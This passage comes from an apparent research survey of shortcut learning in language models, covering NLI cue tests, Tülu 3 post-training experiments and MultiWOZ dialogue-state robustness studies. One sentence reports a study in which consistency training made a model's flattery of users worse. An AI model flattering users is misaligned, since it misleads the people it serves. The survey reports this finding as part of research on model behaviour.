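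GPT-3 became more accurate but less attentive when its prompt included examples, without any further training. With no examples, its accuracy on MultiNLI was 53.7% and its attentiveness 92.9%. With three examples of each label, its accuracy rose to 77.4% and its attentiveness fell to 62.0%. Nine examples are hardly enough to teach a model new cues in hypotheses. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the benchmark before and memorised labels. The same pattern would also appear if GPT-3 mostly answered "neutral" when it had no examples, because "neutral" always counts as attentive after a swap.

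### Removing one cue at a time

A model that keeps its answer when the premise changes must be relying on something in the hypothesis, but neither test identifies which words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests specific cues one at a time.

A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. One pattern returns true if the hypothesis contains a negation such as "never" or "didn't". From 625 proposals for MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate ones, then kept those that were significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of a 5,000-example sample. They then removed near-duplicates and selected the ten strongest patterns.

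They then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa used these patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove it without changing the correct label. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. They counted a pattern as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

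Nine of the ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. When a rewrite left the premise and hypothesis with no more than two words in common, the probability of "entailment" fell by 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. Three patterns associated with contradiction, such as a premise with "there" or "is" followed by a hypothesis with "no", affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Counting phrases in the training data could not have predicted this difference, because both models learned from the same data.

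The remaining cue is a premise with a word like "always" and a hypothesis with a word like "never". It has the strongest association with any label in the data, with the odds of contradiction ten times as high when it is present. Yet it failed on both models, more likely than not because there were too few examples to tell whether they use it. The average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues that passed on BERT, so the cue must have failed on statistical significance. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, perhaps 17 examples in the sample. Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee use, but this result, which they take as proof, is a poor example.

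The sizes of the effects that passed are also uncertain. In an audit of 100 rewrites, six had accidentally changed the correct label. A model that read perfectly would change its answer on those six, which could lower the average probability by up to six points even if it used no shortcut. RoBERTa's near-zero results on three cues suggest that the real distortion is smaller, at least for those cues. When an example contained several cues, the rewrite removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe each effect as an upper bound. Three of BERT's nine cues are versions of word overlap, so they are not three separate shortcuts.

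On two collections of film reviews, none of the 13 cues that Ravuru and Srivastava could test had an effect, although words like "superb" and "stupid" were strongly associated with the labels. They expected this, since people use such words to express the opinion that the model has to detect. The rewrite has to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT evidently recognises those too. This supports Eisenstein's position that a strong correlation between a label and a word like "amazing" can be sound. However, the result comes from a single training run of one model.

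RoBERTa relies on fewer of the ten cues than BERT, but in the random-premise test the base versions of the two are about equally attentive on MultiNLI (73.4% and 74.6%). RoBERTa may also use cues that are hard to express in a line of code, such as topic or style, which Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge their method can't find. A model with few confirmed cues may therefore still have many shortcuts.

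### Shortcuts that a partial-input test misses

Conversely, a dataset can contain artifacts even when a partial-input model fails on it. Feng and colleagues showed this with two artificial versions of SNLI.

In one version of the dataset, every example appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is replaced with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance, because identical inputs have different labels, but a full-input model can predict the label from the premise alone.

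A premise-only test would expose this trick immediately, so the other version splits the answer between the sentences. Feng and colleagues put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F). The two together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
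| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. With both code words, a model can get every answer right by memorising nine combinations, which requires no understanding of English. Counting single words wouldn't reveal the code either, since each code word occurs equally often with every label.

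Real datasets don't contain planted codes, so Feng and colleagues also looked for natural shortcuts that span both sentences. Giving a hypothesis-only BERT model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.10% to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the "hard" examples, those that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong, since (74.6 − 70.1) / (100 − 70.1) ≈ 0.15.

In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model answers "entailment" from the hypothesis alone but correctly answers "contradiction" when "camera" is added, apparently because many of SNLI's training captions describe children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard the extra word as useless to a human reader, which seems about right for "camera". But the last noun of a premise must sometimes be a fair clue. If the hypothesis places somebody at the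 beach and the premise ends in "beach", entailment is a sensible guess. The 15% therefore probably includes some examples that the model solved for a decent reason.

SWAG's makers chose its incorrect answer options to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT still solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that a dataset built this way may be only hard enough to fool the classifiers used to build it.

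The same applies to MultiWOZ. If SimpleTOD's score had collapsed when it received only frequent phrases, the dataset could still have contained shortcuts. A shortcut might combine a stock phrase with a rare hotel name, and the ablation would have removed the name.

### Changing the training data

All the tests so far start with a finished dataset, where a phrase always occurs alongside other features. Users who type "I need to" may also book more trains, write longer messages or talk to a particular wizard, so a model that behaves differently after "I need to" may be responding to any of these. Deleting the rest of the text doesn't separate these possible causes, and it also changes the task.

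A cleaner experiment changes only the link between the cue and the answer. Researchers train one model on data where the link exists and another on data that lacks the link but is otherwise the same. If the models' behavior differs by more than chance variation between training runs, the link must be the cause.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* with Tülu 3, an assistant made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on a mixture of public datasets. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to maths problems with "I hope it is correct". They traced the phrase to problems set out in two numbered parts. The training data has over 100,000 such examples, and 93% of two-part questions have answers with the phrase.

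They trained models on varying numbers of these examples, with the phrase left in or deleted. Models that never saw the phrase in this training never produced it, so it wasn't left over from Llama's original training. Adding examples with the phrase made it more common in the models' answers, and adding examples without it made it rarer. The maths was the same throughout, so these changes must have come from the edited examples.

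In this experiment, the stock phrase is in the answer and the cue is the layout of the question. For MultiWOZ, the experiment is therefore more like the way a system learns a wizard's habitual sign-off than the way "I need to" might lead a system to predict Cambridge. The stock phrase also doesn't make the model worse at maths.

In another of their experiments, the cue is in the question and the model does give wrong answers. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples show how to reject false claims about inventions. For instance, the right reply to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" is that he didn't. The trained model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod if the question has the same form. Murray and colleagues varied the number of examples that reject false claims and the number that answer questions with true premises. Either removing rejections or adding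 answers to true-premise questions reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

Those 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to disagree with users. Leaving out the whole set made the model generally less likely to deny true facts, so the cause extended beyond the 250. An audit of any one phrase could miss this kind of interaction.

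Murray and colleagues also tested the finished model directly by inserting cues into test questions. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, many questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many answers call mathematical software. Tülu 3 can't run the software, so it sometimes invents the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing the problems, the model called the software 50% more often and its accuracy fell. They also laid out 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of a different part of the training data, where answers are short. Tülu 3 wrote 70% less and its performance dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on other data, changed only slightly, so the new layout hadn't made the questions much harder.

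These models have eight billion parameters, which is large compared with BERT but small for 2026. Tülu 3 also has versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same examples. Murray and colleagues tested three behaviors of this kind across the sizes. The smallest model followed the cues most consistently, but the largest had learned them too.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted a cue to see whether later training would remove it. They fine-tuned open models on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with ratings of 3 to 4, and reversed the relationship in the test so that a model that had learned the cue would do badly. They then trained the models further to give consistent answers across different samples or versions of a question, using the models' own outputs instead of human labels.

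This extra training had almost no systematic effect on reliance on the planted cue, though it generally reduced some other faults and made flattery of the user worse. That makes sense, because a model that follows "ambiance" every time is already consistent. Africa and Mani left out runs in which the model didn't learn the planted behaviour, so their experiment tests whether a learned cue persists, not how readily models learn one.

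Planted cues have their own weakness because the experimenter chooses their strength. The placeholders that Qiu and colleagues used in fact verification matched the label perfectly, and a model's use of a perfect cue doesn't reliably show how it would use a weak one. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by weakening a link that already existed.

The same could be done for MultiWOZ by replacing each "I need to", "I want to" and "I would like to" with one of the three chosen at random. The users' requests would stay intact, but the openings would no longer predict the town. Running the original SimpleTOD on test conversations with random openings would show whether it uses the openings, since a model that doesn't use them should score the same. Retraining SimpleTOD on random openings would then show how much of its score depends on the link being in the training data. A large drop in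 either case would be far better evidence of a shortcut than the 34.33 from frequent phrases alone.

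## Repeated names in MultiWOZ and tests with unseen ones

If SimpleTOD often answers "Cambridge" after "I need to", it may have learned only that Cambridge is a common answer in MultiWOZ. Several groups have tested how much state trackers depend on familiar names by putting different names into the test conversations. Scores fall by more than ten points in most of these tests and by more than thirty in some, but the new conversations often differ from the old ones in other ways too.

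### The ten most common entities

The ten most common entities make up about 64% of the entities in the system's replies. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can perform well by learning only a few entities, so their training method includes a step that filters out easy examples.

The figure combines very different kinds of entities, from areas of town to train numbers. Restaurants have five possible areas, while the dataset has 2,462 train numbers, so a typical area would occur more often than a typical train number even if the values within each kind were equally common.

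Suppose replies mention areas 500 times, spread evenly over five areas, and hotels 500 times, spread evenly over 50 hotels. The ten most common entities are then the five areas and any five hotels, which make up 550 of the 1,000 mentions, or 55%. But a model that has to name a hotel has only a 1 in 50 chance of guessing the right one. How much guessing could help depends on how common the most common value is within each slot.

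### Entropy within a slot

Qian and colleagues measured how often names repeat in the slots of MultiWOZ's dialogue state. In dialogues about trains, Cambridge is the destination about 50% of the time. If all 13 destinations were equally common, the figure would be about 8%.

They summarise each slot with two numbers. If a slot has R possible values and value i makes up a share $r_i$ of the occurrences in the training data, its *normalised Shannon entropy* is

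$$\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i \log_R \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

This is 1 if all values are equally common and 0 if only one value ever occurs. The *normalised min-entropy* depends only on the share of the most common value:

$$\log_R \frac{1}{r_{\max}}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper would pick out the rarest value, but the numbers in its table fit the most common one.) Working backwards from the min-entropy gives the share of the most common value:

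| Slot | Normalised entropy | Normalised min-entropy | Implied share of most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotel-parking | 0.217 | 0.060 | 94–96% |
| train-destination | 0.753 | 0.269 | 50% |
| hotel-day | 0.999 | 0.954 | 16% |

The range for parking depends on whether the slot has two or three values. The similar slot for hotel internet has three: "yes" occurs 10,023 times, "no" 326 times and "free" nine times. A tracker that records "yes" whenever a user mentions the internet will rarely be wrong. Guessing the day of a hotel booking would work much less well, since the seven days are about equally common.

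The two numbers for train destinations also reveal something about the other twelve towns. If Cambridge has half the occurrences and the others share the rest equally, the normalised entropy is

$$\tfrac12 \log_{13} 2 + \tfrac12 \log_{13} 24 \approx 0.755.$$

This is the highest value possible when one town has a share of 50%, and the measured value is 0.753, so the other towns must be almost equally common. The departure figures fit the same pattern, with one town at about 48% and twelve others sharing the rest evenly. That town is presumably Cambridge too. If so, nearly every train journey in MultiWOZ starts or ends there, and a user leaving from Ely is almost certainly going to Cambridge.

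This matters for an example that Qian and colleagues give. A user looking for a train says that they want to travel on Wednesday. SimpleTOD correctly records the day, but it also records Cambridge as the destination, which nobody has mentioned. Qian and colleagues suggest that the imbalance explains this, and it probably does. But the guess may be reasonable if the user has already named another town as their starting point, since a human clerk might make the same guess. It would still count as an error in state tracking.

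### Replacing the names

The ordinary test set can't show whether a tracker has memorised names, because it contains almost no new ones. In *CoCo*, Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) report that the training data contains 98.4% of the hotel names in the test set, 96.8% of the restaurant names and 99.4% of the train destinations. A tracker that copies names from the conversation and one that picks them from a memorised list could therefore get the same score.

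To tell the two apart, Qian and colleagues made a test set with unseen names. For each slot in MultiWOZ, they looked for a similar slot in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, another large collection of task-oriented conversations, and used its values as replacements. For example, "Bridge Guest House" became "Best Western of Long Beach". They changed the correct answers to match the new conversations, so a tracker that takes its answers from the conversation should do about as well as before.

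With unseen names, DST-BART's joint goal accuracy fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. This is a drop of 29 percentage points, or 52% of the original score, though Qian and colleagues call it a 29% drop. DST-BART is a version of BART, a pre-trained language model with about 400 million parameters, that they trained further on state tracking. They write that the drop affected "models", but they report no scores with unseen names for TRADE and SimpleTOD, the other models they tested in the paper.

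The share of correct values must have fallen by less than 29 points, because joint goal accuracy requires every slot to be right. If a state has five slots and a tracker gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole state right 59% of the time. At 80% per slot, it gets the whole state right 33% of the time, so a ten-point drop on each slot lowers joint goal accuracy by 26 points.

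One conversation from the new test set shows both the problem with the model and a possible problem with the test. The system offers a guesthouse with the new name "Hotel Kings Cross", and the user accepts. DST-BART instead records "a and b guest house", which neither speaker has mentioned and which it presumably remembers from training. The model can still copy some new names, since it correctly takes "Cinelux Almaden Cinema", also new, from the user's last message.

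But the answer marked correct for this conversation also includes Saint John's College, which neither speaker mentions. This may be the original attraction, left in the answer when the researchers inserted the cinema. If they scored the model against this answer, no tracker could have got the turn right by reading the conversation. A single example can't show how often this happens, but some of the 29 points may come from faulty answers in the new test set.

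### Restaurants as railway stations

Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data*, found a different weakness in the same test set. They say the replacement names don't suit their slots. A hotel may get the name of a street, and a railway station may get the name of a restaurant. This conflicts with Qian and colleagues' statement that they matched each slot with a similar one.

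Heck and colleagues tested their tracker, TripPy-R, and its predecessor, TripPy, on this set and on one from their earlier work. The earlier set replaces most values with fictional but plausible ones, using the same substitute each time a value appears, and 84% of its values are new. The table shows joint goal accuracy in percent, with a dash where no score was reported.

| Tracker | Original test set | Plausible fictional values | Set by Qian and colleagues |
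|---|---|---|---|
| DST-BART | 56.0 | – | 27.0 |
| TripPy | 55.3 | 40.1 | 29.2 |
| TripPy-R | 56.0 | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| TripPy-R with offered names hidden | – | 43.0 | 36.0 |

TripPy-R loses about 14 points with plausible values and 26 with the set by Qian and colleagues, even though that set replaces only names and places. The difference suggests that unsuitable names cause much of the larger drop.

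TripPy-R's design makes memorised names an unlikely cause of its fall in score. For each slot, a component called a slot gate predicts whether the latest turn contains a value and where to find it. The model can copy the value from the user's words, take it from the system's last offer, or reuse another slot's value. DST-BART can generate any words, but TripPy-R mostly copies, so it has much less opportunity to insert a hotel that nobody mentioned. It still scores only 2.7 points higher than DST-BART, so a large fall on this test set is not enough to show that a model has memorised names.

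Heck and colleagues trace most of TripPy-R's drop in performance to the slot gate. The gate's performance dropped by a relative 23.3% on train slots, but by only 6.4% on the others. When a train's destination has the name of a restaurant, the gate often fails to recognise it as a train destination. Performance dropped less on taxi slots, presumably because people take taxis to all kinds of places.

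This still relies on names, even though the surrounding words make the right slot clear. But it is more reasonable than memorising a list, since a human clerk who heard "I need a train to Pizza Hut" would also hesitate. Heck and colleagues reduced this reliance by hiding the names that the system had offered, which forced the model to use the surrounding words. The score on the set by Qian and colleagues rose by 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 on the plausible values.

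The habit can cause errors with real names too. In a small dataset of conversations about cinema tickets, Heck and colleagues found that models regularly recorded the film title "Last Christmas" as a date. The error disappeared when they replaced some values in the training conversations with random words, so the model had to learn from the context. On the original MultiWOZ test set, the same technique raised the score by only 1.2 points.

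### Familiar names at different frequencies

The tests above both introduce unseen names and remove the imbalance among the old ones. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Matters*, came closer to testing the imbalance alone. They replaced values with others that MultiWOZ already lists for the same slot, so a train destination usually became another train destination, though some replacements were absent from the training conversations. They tested TRADE and two similarly designed trackers, varying the share of values replaced.

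| Values replaced | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE's joint goal accuracy | 49.1 | 45.9 | 26.0 | 15.5 |

The other two trackers declined in almost the same way, losing 33 and 35 points. In the fully altered test set, Cambridge accounted for 3.7% of train departures, down from 46.8%. TRADE's F1 score on Cambridge as a departure town fell from 0.956 to 0.321. The name appeared very often in the training data, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. More likely, TRADE had learned to predict Cambridge in certain contexts, and that prediction was now usually wrong.

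TRADE decides whether a slot has a value and then generates the value. Huang and colleagues measured the two steps separately. Accuracy on the decision fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%, although this average may include many empty slots, which are easy. Accuracy on the values fell from 89.5% to 56.8%. TRADE can generate a value from its vocabulary or copy it from the conversation. As Huang and colleagues replaced more values, TRADE relied more on its vocabulary for train slots, when it should have copied more of the unexpected names from the conversation.

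So TRADE mostly fails at producing the value, while TripPy-R mostly fails at recognising that there is one. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues used values that suit their slots. That choice also makes their result better evidence that a model relies on remembered answers than TripPy-R's drop in performance on unsuitable names is.

Replacing values at random is an imperfect test of the imbalance. The list of permitted values is messy, and Qian and colleagues recount that the MultiWOZ 2.2 team found that 21% of the values in it didn't match the database. Picking replacements at random from this list makes odd spellings more common than they are in real conversations. Random replacement also breaks the rule that nearly every train starts or ends in Cambridge. A tracker that had learned this rule would lose points, even though such a rule would hold for the trains a real clerk in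 Cambridge deals with.

### New values in rare combinations

Li and colleagues tested three trackers (TRADE, TripPy and SimpleTOD) on two kinds of change. They first replaced values in the user's latest message, except those the system had already mentioned, so that the conversation stayed coherent. Scores fell by up to 11.8 points when the new values came from MultiWOZ's test set and did not occur in its training set. For slots such as the hotel area, where the training set already has every value, they had to use familiar ones. With values from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotel names from Wikipedia, all three trackers lost about ten points more.

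They then changed which pieces of information a user gives together. In MultiWOZ, users who say how many people a restaurant booking is for usually give the day and time in the same message. These users rarely mention the type of food as well, so the dataset has few requests like "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people", even though such requests sound natural.

Li and colleagues produced such messages in three steps:

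1. Change what the user wants in a turn by dropping some slots, changing the values of others and adding new ones.
2. Have a language model write a message that expresses the new wishes and fits the system's previous turn.
3. Discard any message that leaves out a required value or appears to mention a slot that it shouldn't.

When no generated message passed the filters, Li and colleagues replaced the values in the original message instead. With rare combinations and outside values, TRADE's joint goal accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. The lower score is close to 13.8%, the share of turns in the original test that TRADE got right and that added nothing to the state. TripPy's score fell from 61.3% to 35.5%. (Its original score is higher here than in the table above because Li and colleagues used SimpleTOD's scoring rules.) Rewording the users' messages alone lowered the trackers' scores by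 at most two points.

Bad test conversations probably don't explain the fall. Three judges compared 100 generated messages with the originals in otherwise unchanged conversations. They found that 96% of the messages with rare combinations expressed exactly the intended wishes, compared with 85% of the human messages. They judged 82% of the generated messages and 87% of the human ones to be human-like.

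Li and colleagues also repeated the test with one type of change left out at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much each contributes:

| Test conversations | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 26.2 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| No added slots | 30.4 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| No changed values | 34.1 | 40.9 | 48.3 |

TRADE and SimpleTOD, which generate values word by word, do worse with new values than with added slots. TripPy, which copies values, does slightly worse with added slots. We would expect this if memorised values were part of the problem for the models that can produce them.

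Finally, Li and colleagues added generated conversations to the training data, using a separate set of outside names. TripPy's score on the rare combinations rose from 35.5% to 56.2%, while its score on the original test rose from 61.3% to 62.6%. The same program generated both the new training conversations and the new test, so TripPy may have partly learned the program's style. Still, the result suggests that the original test is a poor measure of how well a tracker handles new requests, since TripPy improved by over 20 points on the new test but only 1.3 on the original.

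These trackers are all small by the standards of 2026. A large language model that tracks the state from instructions in a prompt, without training on MultiWOZ, should be less likely to predict Cambridge by default. But MultiWOZ has been public since 2018, so the model's pretraining data may include the conversations and their labels. Replacing the names would be an easy way to check for this, provided that the new names suit their slots.

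### Whether the imbalance is a fault

Qian and colleagues left the imbalance in the training data. They don't regard it as an error and argue that better models should deal with it. In their view, it partly reflects the real world, because people conducted the conversations, and it can help a model learn from limited data. They suggest that the days and party sizes are balanced because somebody made them up uniformly, while types of food follow real demand.

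This is convincing for some slots. Few people insist on a hotel *without* parking, so a tracker that predicts "yes" has learned something true about hotel guests. A clerk in Cambridge would also naturally deal mostly with trains to and from Cambridge. But a program generated the users' goals from the database, so the frequencies don't necessarily reflect what travellers want. The twelve destinations other than Cambridge are almost equally common, and real passengers surely don't divide so evenly among them.

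How much the imbalance matters also depends on how the system is used. A tracker for one tourist office could memorise every hotel in town and work well until a new one opened. If its makers wanted to sell it to another town, they could learn little from its score on the original test set about how well it would work there. New names are a bigger problem for systems that choose from a fixed list, like the entity predictor in Yang and colleagues' dialogue system, because these systems can't name a hotel outside the list.

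### Inconsistent labels that lower scores

Memorised names can make scores too high, but Qian and colleagues also found that inconsistent annotation in MultiWOZ makes them too low. In two similar conversations, a user asks for architecture in the centre, the system suggests All Saints Church, and the user asks for more details. One wizard recorded the church's name in the dialogue state and the other didn't. Most of the disagreements are about whether to record something the system had proposed.

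A tracker can't learn a rule for recording suggested names if the annotators didn't follow one. If they record a suggested name half the time, at random, even a tracker that understands the conversation perfectly will match their labels on only half of these turns. The state also accumulates over the conversation, so one mismatch can cause every later turn to be marked wrong.

Qian and colleagues added the missing values to the test set by hand, then wrote rules to make similar changes to the training and development sets. The corrections affected over 70% of the dialogues. In a check of 100 changed and 100 unchanged dialogues, they found errors in three and four respectively. They then retrained three trackers and measured joint goal accuracy:

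| Tracker | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 44.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| SimpleTOD | 54.7 | 53.6 | 62.1 |
| DST-BART | 57.9 | 56.0 | 67.4 |

The paper reports an improvement of 7% to 10% over version 2.2. Its table shows gains of 8.5 to 11.4 points over that version and 7.4 to 10.8 over version 2.1, so the reported range may refer to version 2.1. The models didn't necessarily become that much better at reading conversations. For example, SimpleTOD had already recorded All Saints Church before the correction, but this was counted as a mistake because the old label was wrong. More consistent training labels probably helped too, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of correcting the labels used for scoring.

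The inconsistency also hid a difference between models. SimpleTOD and DST-BART scored within the margin of error of each other on version 2.2, but more than five points apart on the corrected labels. Some of the remaining errors are trivial, such as recording "Huntingdon Marriott Hotel" when the label is "Huntingdon Marriott". When Qian and colleagues accepted answers that were at least 90% similar to the label, DST-BART's score on the corrected data rose again, from 67.4% to 72.3%.

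Subtracting the 29 points lost on unseen names from the corrected score would not give DST-BART's true ability, because the model that lost those points had learned from the inconsistent labels. Those labels may have made it worse at deciding when to record a name that the system offered, such as the Hotel Kings Cross, which it failed to record. Training it on the corrected labels and then testing it with unseen names would show how much of the loss remains.

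## Scores on reworded, re-split and new dialogues

Dialogue systems in use face other changes besides new names. Yang and colleagues also changed the wording of users' requests, the split between training and test data, the topic, and finally the whole dataset. Each time, they scored the replies with Entity F1 and BLEU. The table gives the results for SimpleTOD, which they trained without trying to discourage shortcuts.

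| Test | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 35.80 | 20.20 |
| Words paraphrased | 11.19 | 9.25 |
| Words deleted | 12.02 | 9.19 |
| Sentences paraphrased | 14.37 | 10.63 |
| Sentence inserted | 15.35 | 10.45 |
| New split with fewer shared phrases | 15.57 | 12.79 |
| Restaurants left out of training | 14.46 | 13.78 |
| Attractions left out of training | 10.03 | 11.82 |
| Trains left out of training | 3.38 | 13.77 |
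| Hotels left out of training | 3.36 | 11.16 |
| SMD, another dataset | 13.41 | 13.87 |
| SGD, another dataset | 5.75 | 7.51 |

SimpleTOD loses more than half its F1 on every test, so its score on the original test set is a poor guide to its performance on other dialogues. Yang and colleagues expected such a drop from a system that relies on spurious cues. But each test also changes something besides the cues, so a system without shortcuts would probably lose points too.

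The losses are also surprisingly similar across systems. On each of the eleven altered tests, GLMP gets 89% to 92% of SimpleTOD's F1, and DF-Net gets 97% to 99%. We would expect such different designs to learn somewhat different shortcuts and so lose points on different tests. They may have learned the same shortcuts to the same degree, but it seems more likely that the size of the drop depends largely on something all the systems share, such as the edits, the metric or the way of filling in names.

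### Reworded requests

For the first four altered tests, Yang and colleagues trained the systems on the original conversations and changed only the users' messages in the test set. They used nlpaug, an off-the-shelf program for altering text, at its default settings, and kept the same correct replies. They don't report checking whether users were still asking for the same thing in the altered messages.

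Programs of this kind sometimes change a sentence's meaning. *NATURE* (Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) lists BERT's substitutes for "quickly" in "I said it quickly", which include "fast" but also "slow", "deep" and "large", because BERT chooses words that fit the sentence, whatever they mean. Yang and colleagues don't explain how their program chose its substitutes. If it turned "a cheap hotel in the north" into "a cheap hotel in the south", a system that interpreted the request correctly would recommend a hotel in the south and be marked wrong.

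Deleting words at random can't show whether a system relies on stock phrases or on content. If a program deletes each word with a probability of 0.3, a three-word phrase survives intact with a probability of 0.7³, or about 34%, whether it is "I need to" or "Huntingdon Marriott Hotel". A system that relied only on stock phrases and one that relied only on names would both do badly.

Random deletion lowered SimpleTOD's F1 by 23.78 points, which is still puzzling because the frequent-phrase ablation deliberately deleted words too and lowered it by only 1.47. One explanation, which supports Yang and colleagues, is that the ablation kept the cues, while random deletion breaks them up. The other is that SimpleTOD was trained on the reduced text in the ablation but had not seen broken sentences before this test. Sugawara and colleagues found that retraining on shuffled text recovered well over half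 of the performance a reading model had lost, so unfamiliar input could account for a good part of the gap.

Inserting a sentence lowers F1 to 15.35. This drop is harder to explain by broken cues, because the insertion presumably leaves every original word in place, and a system that relied on "I need to" would still find the phrase. The new sentence may introduce cues of its own or contain a different request. Yang and colleagues call this the most challenging of the four tests, which is true for their debiased systems, but it is the mildest for the ordinary ones.

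They also write that BLEU drops by 10 points for most systems. Three of the five ordinary systems started with about 7 points or less, so only SimpleTOD and their own undebiased model could lose that much. GLMP's BLEU falls from 6.22 to 5.29 at worst, while its F1 falls by more than half, because its sentences stay much the same but it gets the names in them wrong.

### Edits that people checked

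In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) altered MultiWOZ 2.3 more carefully. Their program leaves names and other values alone when it replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words. When it does replace a value, it changes the label to match. For paraphrases, a language model writes a new message from a description of what the user wants, and the program discards messages with missing or extra information. Annotators checked 1,000 messages from each altered test set and judged at least 95% of the messages reasonable and at least 96% of the labels correct.

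The models in this study don't write replies. They identify what a user's message does, for example that it gives Cambridge as a destination. BERT had these F1 scores:

| Test messages | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.40 |
| Words changed | 90.96 |
| Paraphrased | 88.51 |
| With hesitations and self-corrections | 85.98 |
| Read aloud by a program and transcribed by another | 82.35 |

The paraphrases changed 74% of the words, but BERT lost less than five points. SimpleTOD lost more than 21 on the sentence paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used. SimpleTOD's task is harder, so the quality of the edits can't explain the whole difference. It has to interpret the request, consult the database and name the same hotel as the wizard, and an error at any step loses the point. However, BERT's result shows that a model can learn from MultiWOZ to interpret requests in unfamiliar words.

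BERT scored much lower on speech from real users. Liu and colleagues asked people to express the content of test messages aloud in their own way, then transcribed their speech automatically. BERT's F1 on the resulting 240 messages was 65.22. Transcription errors caused some of the loss, but 44% of BERT's errors involved varied wording. Automatic edits may therefore overstate a model's robustness when done carefully and understate it when done carelessly.

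Training on edited messages recovered a larger share of the loss on edited messages than on real users' messages. BERT's average on the four altered test sets rose from 86.95 to 91.06, recovering nearly two thirds of the loss. On the real users' messages it rose from 65.22 to 69.12, recovering about a seventh of the loss. The model may partly have learned patterns specific to the editing program.

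*NATURE* covers requests to voice assistants, such as "play party anthems", from three datasets other than MultiWOZ. The model has to identify the user's intent and mark the words that give details, and an answer counts as correct only if everything is right. The researchers made one small change to each request by adding a filler such as "actually", replacing a word with a supposed synonym, or swapping in a similar-sounding word.

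A BERT-based system averaged 80.6% accuracy across the three datasets on the original requests and 59.0% after a random change. Accuracy fell to 28.9% when the researchers picked the change that left another BERT model least confident. Fourteen language-technology researchers from outside the project reviewed 120 altered requests and judged the intent label reasonable in 86% to 89% of cases, compared with about 98% for unaltered requests. This suggests that the label no longer fit some requests after the changes, but too few to explain the larger drops in accuracy.

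The most convincing losses come from changes that can hardly alter the meaning of a request. Adding a phrase like "if you can" at the end lowered average accuracy to 40.3%. On the SNIPS dataset, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 13.1%, although the model still identified 97.7% of the intents, so the errors must be in the details of the requests. In "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist if you can", the model probably treats "if you can" as part of the playlist's name, because requests in the training data often end with a name and never with a filler phrase.

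Adding or removing a final punctuation mark lowered the average further, to 26.6%. If the program attached the full stop to the last word, formatting may explain some of that loss. Otherwise, it is a clear case of the model using the end of the request as a shortcut to find the end of a name.

### Shuffled words and perplexity

An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) damaged the conversation history in ten ways and found that this rarely affected dialogue models much. They tested two recurrent networks and a small transformer on four datasets, none of them MultiWOZ. Like Yang and colleagues, they trained on intact conversations and altered only the test histories.

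Shuffling the words within every message barely affected the transformer. One of the recurrent networks gave the same reply, "How much is it?", to a conversation about a silk coat and to a nonsensical, scrambled version of it.

Sankar and colleagues measured the effect by *perplexity*. For a human reply of n words $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and a history x, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)\right).$$

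A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Here the model predicts each word of the human reply from the history and the correct words before it, rather than writing its own reply. Those correct words make up for some of the damage to the history.

Perplexity averages over all the words, whereas Entity F1 counts only the names. Suppose a 15-word reply contains one name, and an edit lowers the probability of the right name from 50% to 25%, so that a wrong one overtakes it. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by a factor of $2^{1/15}$, or about 5%. But the system now gives the wrong name, so its F1 on that reply falls from 100 to 0. The same behaviour could therefore explain both studies' results.

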